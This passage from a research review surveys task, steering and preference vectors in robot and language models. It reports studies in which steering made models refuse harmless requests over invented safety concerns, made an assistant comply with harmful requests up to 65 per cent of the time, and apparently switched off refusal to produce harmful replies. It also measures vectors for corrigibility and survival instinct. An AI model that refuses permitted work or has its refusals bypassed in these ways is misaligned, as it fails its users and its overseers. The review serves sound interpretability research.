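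The vectors also encode something narrower than their names suggest. In one task, Li put orange juice where the wine bottle had stood during training and moved the bottle elsewhere within reach. Given the vector and instruction for moving the wine bottle, the arm went to the bottle's old position and picked up the juice. On four tasks of this kind, success averaged 85 per cent. In another test, π0 and three other robot models received the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" for any target in the centre of the scene, and a similar instruction about alphabet soup for any target at the top right. They still succeeded 86 to 99 per cent of the time. When Li moved the targets away from those two places, all four models failed every time, which suggests that they treated "cream cheese" roughly as a name for the place where the cream cheese used to be.

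### Adding skills to a robot's weights

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, applied weight task vectors to another robot model on LIBERO. They fine-tuned a base model on each task separately to get the vectors, then added them to the base model or to a multitask model that could already do all ten tasks. The table gives results for opening a drawer and for putting a bowl on the stove, with 20 attempts per figure:

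| Starting model | Change to the weights | Drawer | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | Subtract the drawer vector | 0% | 100% |
| Multitask | Add the drawer vector | 50% | 90% |
| Multitask | Add the average of both vectors | 90% | 100% |
| Multitask | Add the sum of both vectors | 0% | 5% |
| Base | Add the drawer vector | 95% | – |
| Base | Add the average of both vectors | 0% | 0% |

The third row shows that the average did little harm, not that it added two skills, because the unedited multitask model already scored at least 95 per cent on both tasks. Adding the drawer vector to this model halved its success with the drawer, to 50 per cent. A random change of the same size left success at 75 per cent, but with so few attempts the difference could be chance.

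The base model is the real test, because there the vectors have to supply the skills. A single vector supplied them, but the average of two did not. Averaging halves each vector, which may partly explain the failure. Two standard merging methods, designed to make task vectors interfere less, also scored zero on both tasks. The combined change to the weights must have damaged the skills themselves, because the robot had to do only one task per attempt and the two goals weren't competing for control of the arm.

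The length of the combined vector also matters. The drawer and bowl vectors are nearly orthogonal, so their sum is about 1.4 times as long as either one, and their average is about 0.7 times as long. But length can't fully explain the results, since the same average was harmless in the multitask model and useless in the base model.

Subtracting a task's vector removed that skill more reliably than it preserved the others. Wang and colleagues subtracted the vector for each of ten tasks at full strength. Five vectors suppressed their own task and left other tasks partly intact, three, including the bowl vector, failed to suppress their own task, and two destroyed every skill. They then tuned the strength of the five successful vectors and tested them from new starting positions. Success on all five target tasks stayed at zero, but the other tasks kept 52 per cent of their original success on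 average, and 4 per cent in the worst case. Subtracting two vectors at once, at reduced strength, left the other tasks at 10 per cent, and subtracting three left them at zero.

The angle between vectors didn't predict this damage. The average cosine was close to 0.01 in every set of tasks tested, including sets in which removing one skill destroyed nearly all the others. Errors on recorded demonstrations didn't reliably predict failure either. Adding two vectors raised those errors less than subtracting one did, but it was the addition that made the robot fail. In live use, each slightly wrong movement changes the robot's next observation, so small errors can build up.

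After 250 steps of retraining, the model with the drawer skill subtracted opened the drawer in 85 per cent of attempts, while a model that had never learned the task still never succeeded. Wang and colleagues conclude that subtraction probably masks a skill instead of erasing it. All their results come from simulation, and most rely on one training run per vector. When they retrained the drawer expert twice and subtracted the new vectors at full strength, success with the drawer fell to 5 per cent in one case but only to 70 per cent in the other.

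### Goals that outlast their training

Inferring an agent's goal from a vector assumes that the agent has learned the goal its developers intended. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents pursue outside their training. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them on a second object. Afterwards they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, some with colours or shapes that the agent had never seen.

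The choices fit a ranking surprisingly well. For each of the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, the researchers fitted one score per object to three quarters of the pairs. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. This test could have failed, because no set of scores fits circular preferences.

However, the agents' preferences often differed from the training goal. Agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, so an agent trained on red crosses might pursue crosses of any colour. Agents also kept preferring features of the first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them.

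To explain this, Brown and Young model an object's value as a sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the goal as a whole reaches a target value. In a simplified version, let the target be 1, let every feature start at zero and let all features learn equally fast:

| Feature | After red cross | After red cross, then red ring | After red ring only |
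|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, a red ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only 0.25 each to "red" and "ring". "Cross" keeps its old value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The agent now values a red ring at 1 and a red cross at 1.25, so it prefers its old goal to its new one. Training on the two goals in turn therefore gives a different result from training on each separately and adding the values, which would give 1 for red and 0.5 for each shape.

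The same training to seek red rings thus changes the agent by (0.25, 0.25) or (0.5, 0.5), depending on what it learned before. If real networks behave similarly, a vector that records the effect of training on a goal is specific to the model it came from, even when values are perfectly additive over features. That could partly explain why the same weight vector affects the base and multitask robots differently, although nobody has tested this.

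The full model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one that ignored the first stage of training. But a version that ignored only the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order probably explains a small part of the differences between agents. All the agents had the same architecture and learned in the same kind of maze. Brown and Young fitted the feature values to the agents' choices and did not look for them in the activations, so the results don't show that a network stores its goal as a vector.

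Even if someone extracts such a vector, the training mazes can't show what it represents. In a maze whose only object is a red ring, an agent that seeks red things, one that seeks rings and one that seeks only red rings all behave alike, so a vector from any of them could be labeled "red ring". To tell them apart, an experimenter has to give the agent choices that separate the features, such as a black ring against a red cross, both before and after adding the vector.

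## Transferring preferences between contexts, users and models

A preference is a ranking over options, and a utility gives each option a number that reproduces the ranking. Brown and Young's maze agents had simple preferences, in which an object's utility was a value for its colour plus a value for its shape. If a utility is a sum of separate parts, someone can in principle take one part and add it elsewhere, but many ordinary preferences can't be written as such a sum.

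### When a utility is a sum

Suppose the options are replies that differ in length, tone and accuracy. An additive utility has the form

u(length, tone, accuracy) = u₁(length) + u₂(tone) + u₃(accuracy)

With this utility, the amount of accuracy a reader would give up for a better tone can't depend on the length of the reply, because the length term cancels in the comparison. This condition is called preferential independence. Gérard Debreu proved the converse in 1960, under some continuity assumptions. If at least three attributes matter, and the trade-offs within any subset of them don't depend on the rest, an additive utility exists.

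Shoes already break the condition. Suppose a pair is worth 10 and either shoe alone is worth 0. Someone who lacks the right shoe would pay nothing for the left one, and someone who has it would pay 10, so the trade-off between money and the left shoe depends on the right shoe. If l and r are +1 when a shoe is present and −1 when it is absent, the decomposition used for shape and colour gives

u = 2.5 + 2.5l + 2.5r + 2.5lr

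Adding the value of a left shoe alone to that of a right shoe alone gives 0, but the pair is worth 10. The interaction term is as large as the effect of either shoe.

A change of scale removes some interactions. If a delivery is worth its quality times its quantity, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking unchanged. No change of scale removes the interaction between a left shoe and a right shoe, because the left shoe's term in the sum would have to add nothing when the right shoe is missing and something when it is present.

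Conditional preferences such as "be brief unless I am studying" fail more completely. Let b be +1 for a brief reply and −1 for a long one, let t be +1 when the user is studying and −1 otherwise, and let the utility be −bt. If the user studies half the time, the average effect of brevity is zero, even though length matters in every conversation. If the user studies a fifth of the time, the average effect is 0.6 in favour of brevity, so a vector built from the average pushes towards short replies even during study. One could instead define the feature as "a length that suits what the user is doing", much as "mine" and "yours" replaced black and white in Othello. The network must then compute the suitable length from the context, because a fixed vector does not contain that information.

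### Turning choices into a vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a context-dependent feature in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave a model two tasks at a time and recorded which one it completed. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They then fitted a utility μ to each task, so that the model picks task A over task B with probability Φ(μ_A − μ_B), where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. A difference of 1 means the model picks A about 84 per cent of the time.

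Next, they showed the model each task on its own and recorded the residual stream at the end of the user's message. They fitted a linear probe, μ̂ = w·x + b, to 4,000 tasks and called w the preference vector. On held-out tasks, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the utilities was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they held out a whole topic, such as fiction, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

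A probe could do this by recognising the kinds of task that the model usually picks. To test this, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed the context. In one experiment, they put a ten-sentence biography before the task and changed one sentence to make the character find a subject fascinating or painfully dull. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the task on that subject stood out in the probe's scores more than any of the other 49. Both versions mention the subject, so the mention alone can't explain the difference.

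### Seven personas

The researchers then used prompts to give Gemma six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty, and measured each persona's utilities separately. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default Assistant, so a probe that only repeated the Assistant's preferences would have predicted the evil persona's worse than chance. When applied to activations from the evil persona, the Assistant's probe predicted that persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24. For all 42 ordered pairs of personas, the transferred probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the second persona's utilities than the first persona's utilities did.

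The transfer is far from complete. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance, and the average over all pairs, 0.44, accounts for 19 per cent. For the 30 pairs that exclude the Assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona whose activations it was reading, and at 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. The probes therefore detect something the personas share, but their predictions also retain much of the original persona's ranking. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71.

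In another test, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless versions and wrote the start of a compliant reply to each. The probe scored the harmless versions higher by 4.52 on average when Gemma played the Assistant, but scored the harmful ones higher by 1.15 when it played the evil persona. A probe trained on the same utilities but applied to a separate text-embedding model did not show this reversal. The gap only shrank in Qwen, and in Gemma when the researchers read the probe at the end of the user's message.

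Results for personas created by fine-tuning are mixed. In a small Llama model, a probe from the ordinary version beat the comparison of utilities for all eleven fine-tuned characters, although the researchers chose the best layer for each. In Qwen, transfer between the Assistant and a fine-tuned sadist was close to zero in both directions (−0.10 and +0.05), but probes trained within each version reached 0.94 and 0.71. The experiments differ in model, character and training, so it is unclear why their results differ.

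### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues steered choices by adding the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other, at layer 23 of Gemma. The strength was at most 6 per cent of the typical activation length. Over this range, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 1 to about 99 per cent, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. The Assistant's vector also steered the six other personas, raising the probability from about 5 to about 95 per cent on average. Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect.

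An earlier write-up of the project described the causal effect as weak. Steering moved the probability by only about 17 percentage points, even though the researchers had selected pairs on which the model was undecided and should have been easy to sway. The vector came from layer 31, close to where the probe predicts utilities best. Later experiments found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26, which probably explains most of the difference between the earlier and later results. The later results at the extremes of steering strength are exploratory, because the researchers settled on the range of strengths after seeing the results.

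The effect did not carry over to Qwen. Its probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but in a pilot with ten pairs, steering moved Qwen's choice by 6 points, compared with 94 for Gemma. Much stronger steering moved it by at most 17. Even in Gemma, the vector is not necessary for choosing. Removing the component along it from every token left the model's choice unchanged in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs.

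### A goal, or how much the persona wants a task

The same vector had different effects on different personas when Gilg and colleagues added it during open-ended conversation. Ratings of the evil persona's evilness rose from 3.1 to 4.9, while the Assistant's stayed at 1.0, the bottom of the scale, at every strength. If the vector encoded a particular goal, such as being helpful or causing harm, it should have pushed both personas towards that goal. A better description is that it encodes how much the current persona wants whatever the text describes. In symbols, the utility of a task for persona p is roughly

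u_p(task) = w·x_p(task) + b

Personas partly share the vector w, but the ranking of tasks comes from x_p, the network's activation for a given task under a given persona. Adding w to another persona's activations therefore does not give that persona the Assistant's preferences. Transferring a preference for mathematics over fraud would require changing how x_p depends on the task.

Gilg and colleagues found that steering towards a harmless task made the evil persona choose it, which suggests that the vector does not simply increase obedience to the persona prompt. They concede that the vector could still reflect how salient a task is in the context. In a further experiment, they copied the activation at the end of the user's message from a prompt with the two tasks in reverse order. This flipped the choice about 84 per cent of the time. It still did so about 31 per cent of the time when the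 receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, which suggests that part of the activation encodes only a position in the prompt, such as "the second one".

The vector also has serious side effects. Adding it to every token at 5 per cent strength raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. Subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless requests over invented safety concerns.

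### Thirty-six writing preferences

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tests 36 vectors for human users' writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The preferences come from a benchmark in which different users want, for example, step-by-step summaries or sarcastic emails. Vectors for bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten most effective in both models, while those for rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten least effective. The researchers suggest that steering works well for traits that affect a whole text evenly, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines.

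Many vectors had weaker effects on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to build them, and the drop was larger for summaries. A few had stronger effects, including the one for tweet style. The two settings used different language models as judges and different rating scales, so some of these changes may come from the judging.

The researchers then applied two vectors at once, still on the short questions. The table shows how far the average trait score fell below its single-vector level, along with the coherence of the text. Both scales run from 0 to 100, and the researchers considered coherence below 75 a problem.

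| Way of combining two vectors | Qwen, fall in trait score | Qwen, coherence | Llama, fall in trait score | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalise, then sum | 29 | 37 | 16 | 56 |
| Different layers | 27 | 41 | 19 | 48 |
| Mean of tuned vectors | 30 | 48 | 20 | 65 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 16 | 40 | 97 | 26 | 95 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 20 | 20 | 76 | 23 | 88 |

With four preferences on the summaries and emails, most methods expressed the traits weakly or not at all. Averaging partly explains this for the unit-vector methods. The mean of n orthogonal unit vectors has a component of 1/n along each, so at a fixed overall strength, each of four preferences gets a quarter of it. The mean's length also falls to half, which fits the finding that coherence rose as the researchers added preferences. Orthogonalising and using different layers avoid this dilution, but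 trait expression still fell and the text became incoherent, which is better evidence that the vectors interfere with each other.

### Preferences in the weights

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, store preferences as weight task vectors. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. For each preference, they fine-tune one copy of a model on the original labels and another on the same data with the labels swapped. The preference vector is the first copy's weights minus the second's:

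φ_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

Adding multiples of several such vectors to the base model is supposed to let a user adjust each preference without retraining.

Swapping the labels only partly reverses the change in the weights. The changes from the base model to the two copies had cosines between −0.47 and −0.71, where exact opposites would have −1. If the two changes are equally long, they share a component of 0.38 to 0.52 of their length. This component presumably reflects things that both copies learned, such as the style of the data. Subtracting one change from the other cancels it, which is also why *Geometry of Values* needed models with opposing preferences. In three models, the full difference gave better results than the positive change alone, but it is also 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, so some of the improvement may come from its greater length.

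Liang and colleagues also added vectors for honesty and for a counsellor's supportive style to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. As a simple test of whether the effects add, the last row below takes the scores with the helpful and harmless vectors and adds the change that each new vector made on its own. A different reward model scored each column, so scores are not comparable across columns.

| Vectors added | Helpful | Harmless | Counselling | Honest |
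|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpful and harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Those two and counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Those two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |
| All four, predicted by adding | 1.92 | 2.69 | 5.81 | −0.34 |

The prediction is almost exact for harmlessness and within 0.3 for counselling and honesty. For helpfulness, adding the separate effects predicts an increase of 0.53 over the two-vector model, but the score fell by 0.38. All four scores are still better than the base model's, so the combination is useful even though the effects do not add.

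Theory gives little reason to expect exact addition here. The standard definition of task arithmetic, which *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies to preference training, assumes that the tasks have no inputs in common, but helpfulness and harmlessness apply to the same requests. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a user asked how characters could escape in a game about robbing a shop. The model still suggested a game with hidden pathways when it had only the harmless vector, but replied that one can't design a game involving cruelty when it had the helpful vector as well.

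Preference vectors also depend on the training method. Across three random seeds, DPO gave almost the same vector each time, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999. Vectors from reinforcement learning with a reward model had average cosine similarities of only 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness, and models that used them refused about 70 to 80 per cent of harmless questions.

### Shared features for many users

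Another way to transfer preferences between users is to give them all the same features and let only the weights differ. The reward for reply y to prompt x is then

r_user(x, y) = w_user·φ(x, y)

Successor features use this form for an agent's rewards. If choices follow the usual logistic model, the log odds that a user prefers y₁ to y₂ are w_user·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)). With ten features, ten numbers describe a new user's preferences, and a modest number of comparisons can estimate them. Adding two users' weights adds their rewards exactly. The best reply for the summed reward may still differ from a blend of their favourite replies, just as the agent that wanted both apples and pears had to go right.

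The features can depend on the prompt as well as the reply, so they can include the product of brevity and studying. A user who wants short replies except when studying then has a negative weight on that product. Without that feature, no weights can represent this preference. Features learned from many users tend to cover the distinctions many of them make, but may lack the one an unusual user cares about most.

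### From one model to another

Two models have separate coordinate systems, often with different numbers of dimensions, so a concept vector from one has no meaning in the other without a translation. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the same texts to both models, recorded the activations, and used least squares to fit a linear map, the matrix T, that predicts the target model's activations from the source model's. Multiplying a steering vector v from the source model by T gives the transferred vector, vT. They tested eleven concepts, including corrigibility (accepting correction), survival instinct, happiness and harmfulness, in both directions between each pair of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

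Their main results look remarkable, because transferred vectors steered about as well as the target model's own. In these tests, however, they fitted T on the same contrasting texts that define the concept. These models have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, and with fewer texts than dimensions a linear map can generally reproduce the target's activations exactly. It then also reproduces the difference between their averages, so vT is the target's own vector by construction. A fairer test fits T on texts about an unrelated concept, which Huang and colleagues also did. The table shows results for Llama-2 as the target, with ranges covering the two source models:

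| Measure in Llama-2 | No steering | Own vector | Map from the concept's texts | Map from unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, multiple choice | 64% | 91% | 91% | 74–84% |
| Corrigibility, rating of free text (0–10) | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.4–5.5 | 5.2–5.6 |
| Survival instinct, multiple choice | 34% | 60% | 60% | 61–64% |
| Survival instinct, rating of free text (0–10) | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.4–5.8 |
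| Harmful replies | 0% | 96% | 96% | 36–94% |

The maps from unrelated texts do transfer something, since replacing T with a random matrix left the models answering the multiple-choice questions at about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. But how well the transfer works depends on the measure. For the seven concepts with both measures, transferred vectors did worse than no steering in 4 of 42 multiple-choice comparisons and in 16 of 42 ratings of free text. Five of those 16 were for survival instinct, although each model's own survival-instinct vector raised the rating.

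The corrigibility results are the best evidence that something like a value can transfer, since both measures improved for every pair of models. The improvement was often small, with ratings on 50 questions rising by 0.1 to 1.3 points. The results for harmfulness are larger but harder to interpret. A vector from the smallest Qwen2 model (0.5 billion parameters) made the 7-billion-parameter model produce harmful replies 88 per cent of the time, while the small model reached at most 54 per cent with the same vector. The vector may mainly switch off refusal, with the larger model supplying the harmful content.

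Huang and colleagues didn't test whether a ranking of options transfers from one model to another. It probably wouldn't with a vector like Gilg and colleagues'. Even if the map worked perfectly, the transferred vector would measure the second model's preference for each task, so it would recover the second model's ranking rather than the first's.

### The circle of human values

In Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, basic human values lie around a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vectors for values have the same arrangement, using a version of the circle with 20 values, 18 degrees apart. It builds a steering vector for each value, subtracts the average of all 20, and compares the cosines between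 the vectors with the cosines of the angles between the values on the circle.

They compare two families of methods. One builds vectors from the difference between activations for answers that express a value and answers that don't. The other optimises a vector to make the model choose the right answers. The table shows the rank correlation with the circle and the gain in choosing the value's answer, in percentage points:

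| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, match | Qwen3.5-9B, gain | Llama-3.1-8B, match | Llama-3.1-8B, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| Difference, in sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Difference, applied as a rotation | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| Difference, applied along a curved path | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| Optimised on answer probabilities (OPT) | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
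| Optimised on preferences (BiPO) | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| Optimised by approximating a training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that optimised vectors may rely on shortcuts that produce the right answers without encoding what the value means. Their claim that optimised vectors and difference methods steer equally well is roughly true for Qwen. In Llama, three of the four difference methods gained more than twice as much as any optimised vector, so the optimised vectors may simply be worse.

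The absence of Schwartz's circle is also weak evidence of a shortcut, because many vectors have the same effect on a behaviour and the optimisation doesn't favour the one whose angles match his theory. A good match could come from the texts, since arguments for neighbouring values share topics and many carry several value labels. Their average activations will therefore be similar whatever the model's values are. The match weakened when the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, but the gap between the two families remained, both in that test and after they paraphrased all the texts.

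The stronger evidence is behavioural. The researchers steered the model towards each value in turn and tested it on the other 19. Difference vectors tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, while optimised vectors showed almost no such pattern. These side effects are desirable if a developer wants the model to respond as a person with that value would, but unwanted if the developer wants to change only that value.

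A perfect circle would also limit addition. Opposite values would cancel, as January and July do, and the sum of equal amounts of two values four steps apart would point towards the value midway between them. A model therefore could not combine self-direction with conformity by adding their vectors. The measured match to a circle is too loose for complete cancellation, and it was weaker in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, where the figure for the difference of means fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

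### From choices to long tasks

Nearly all these experiments measure short choices, multiple-choice answers or single replies. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences also affect what models do next. They measured five leading language models' preferences among various entities using two independent methods, which gave highly consistent results. Without being told to act on these preferences, all five models gave donation advice in line with them and more often refused to recommend donations to the entities they ranked lower.

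The preferences were much less useful for predicting how well the models performed. On yes-or-no reading questions, two models were slightly more accurate for the entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. On complex agentic tasks, Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance. Training may reward completing any accepted task well, whoever benefits. A transferred vector could therefore change which tasks an agent accepts without affecting how well it does them.
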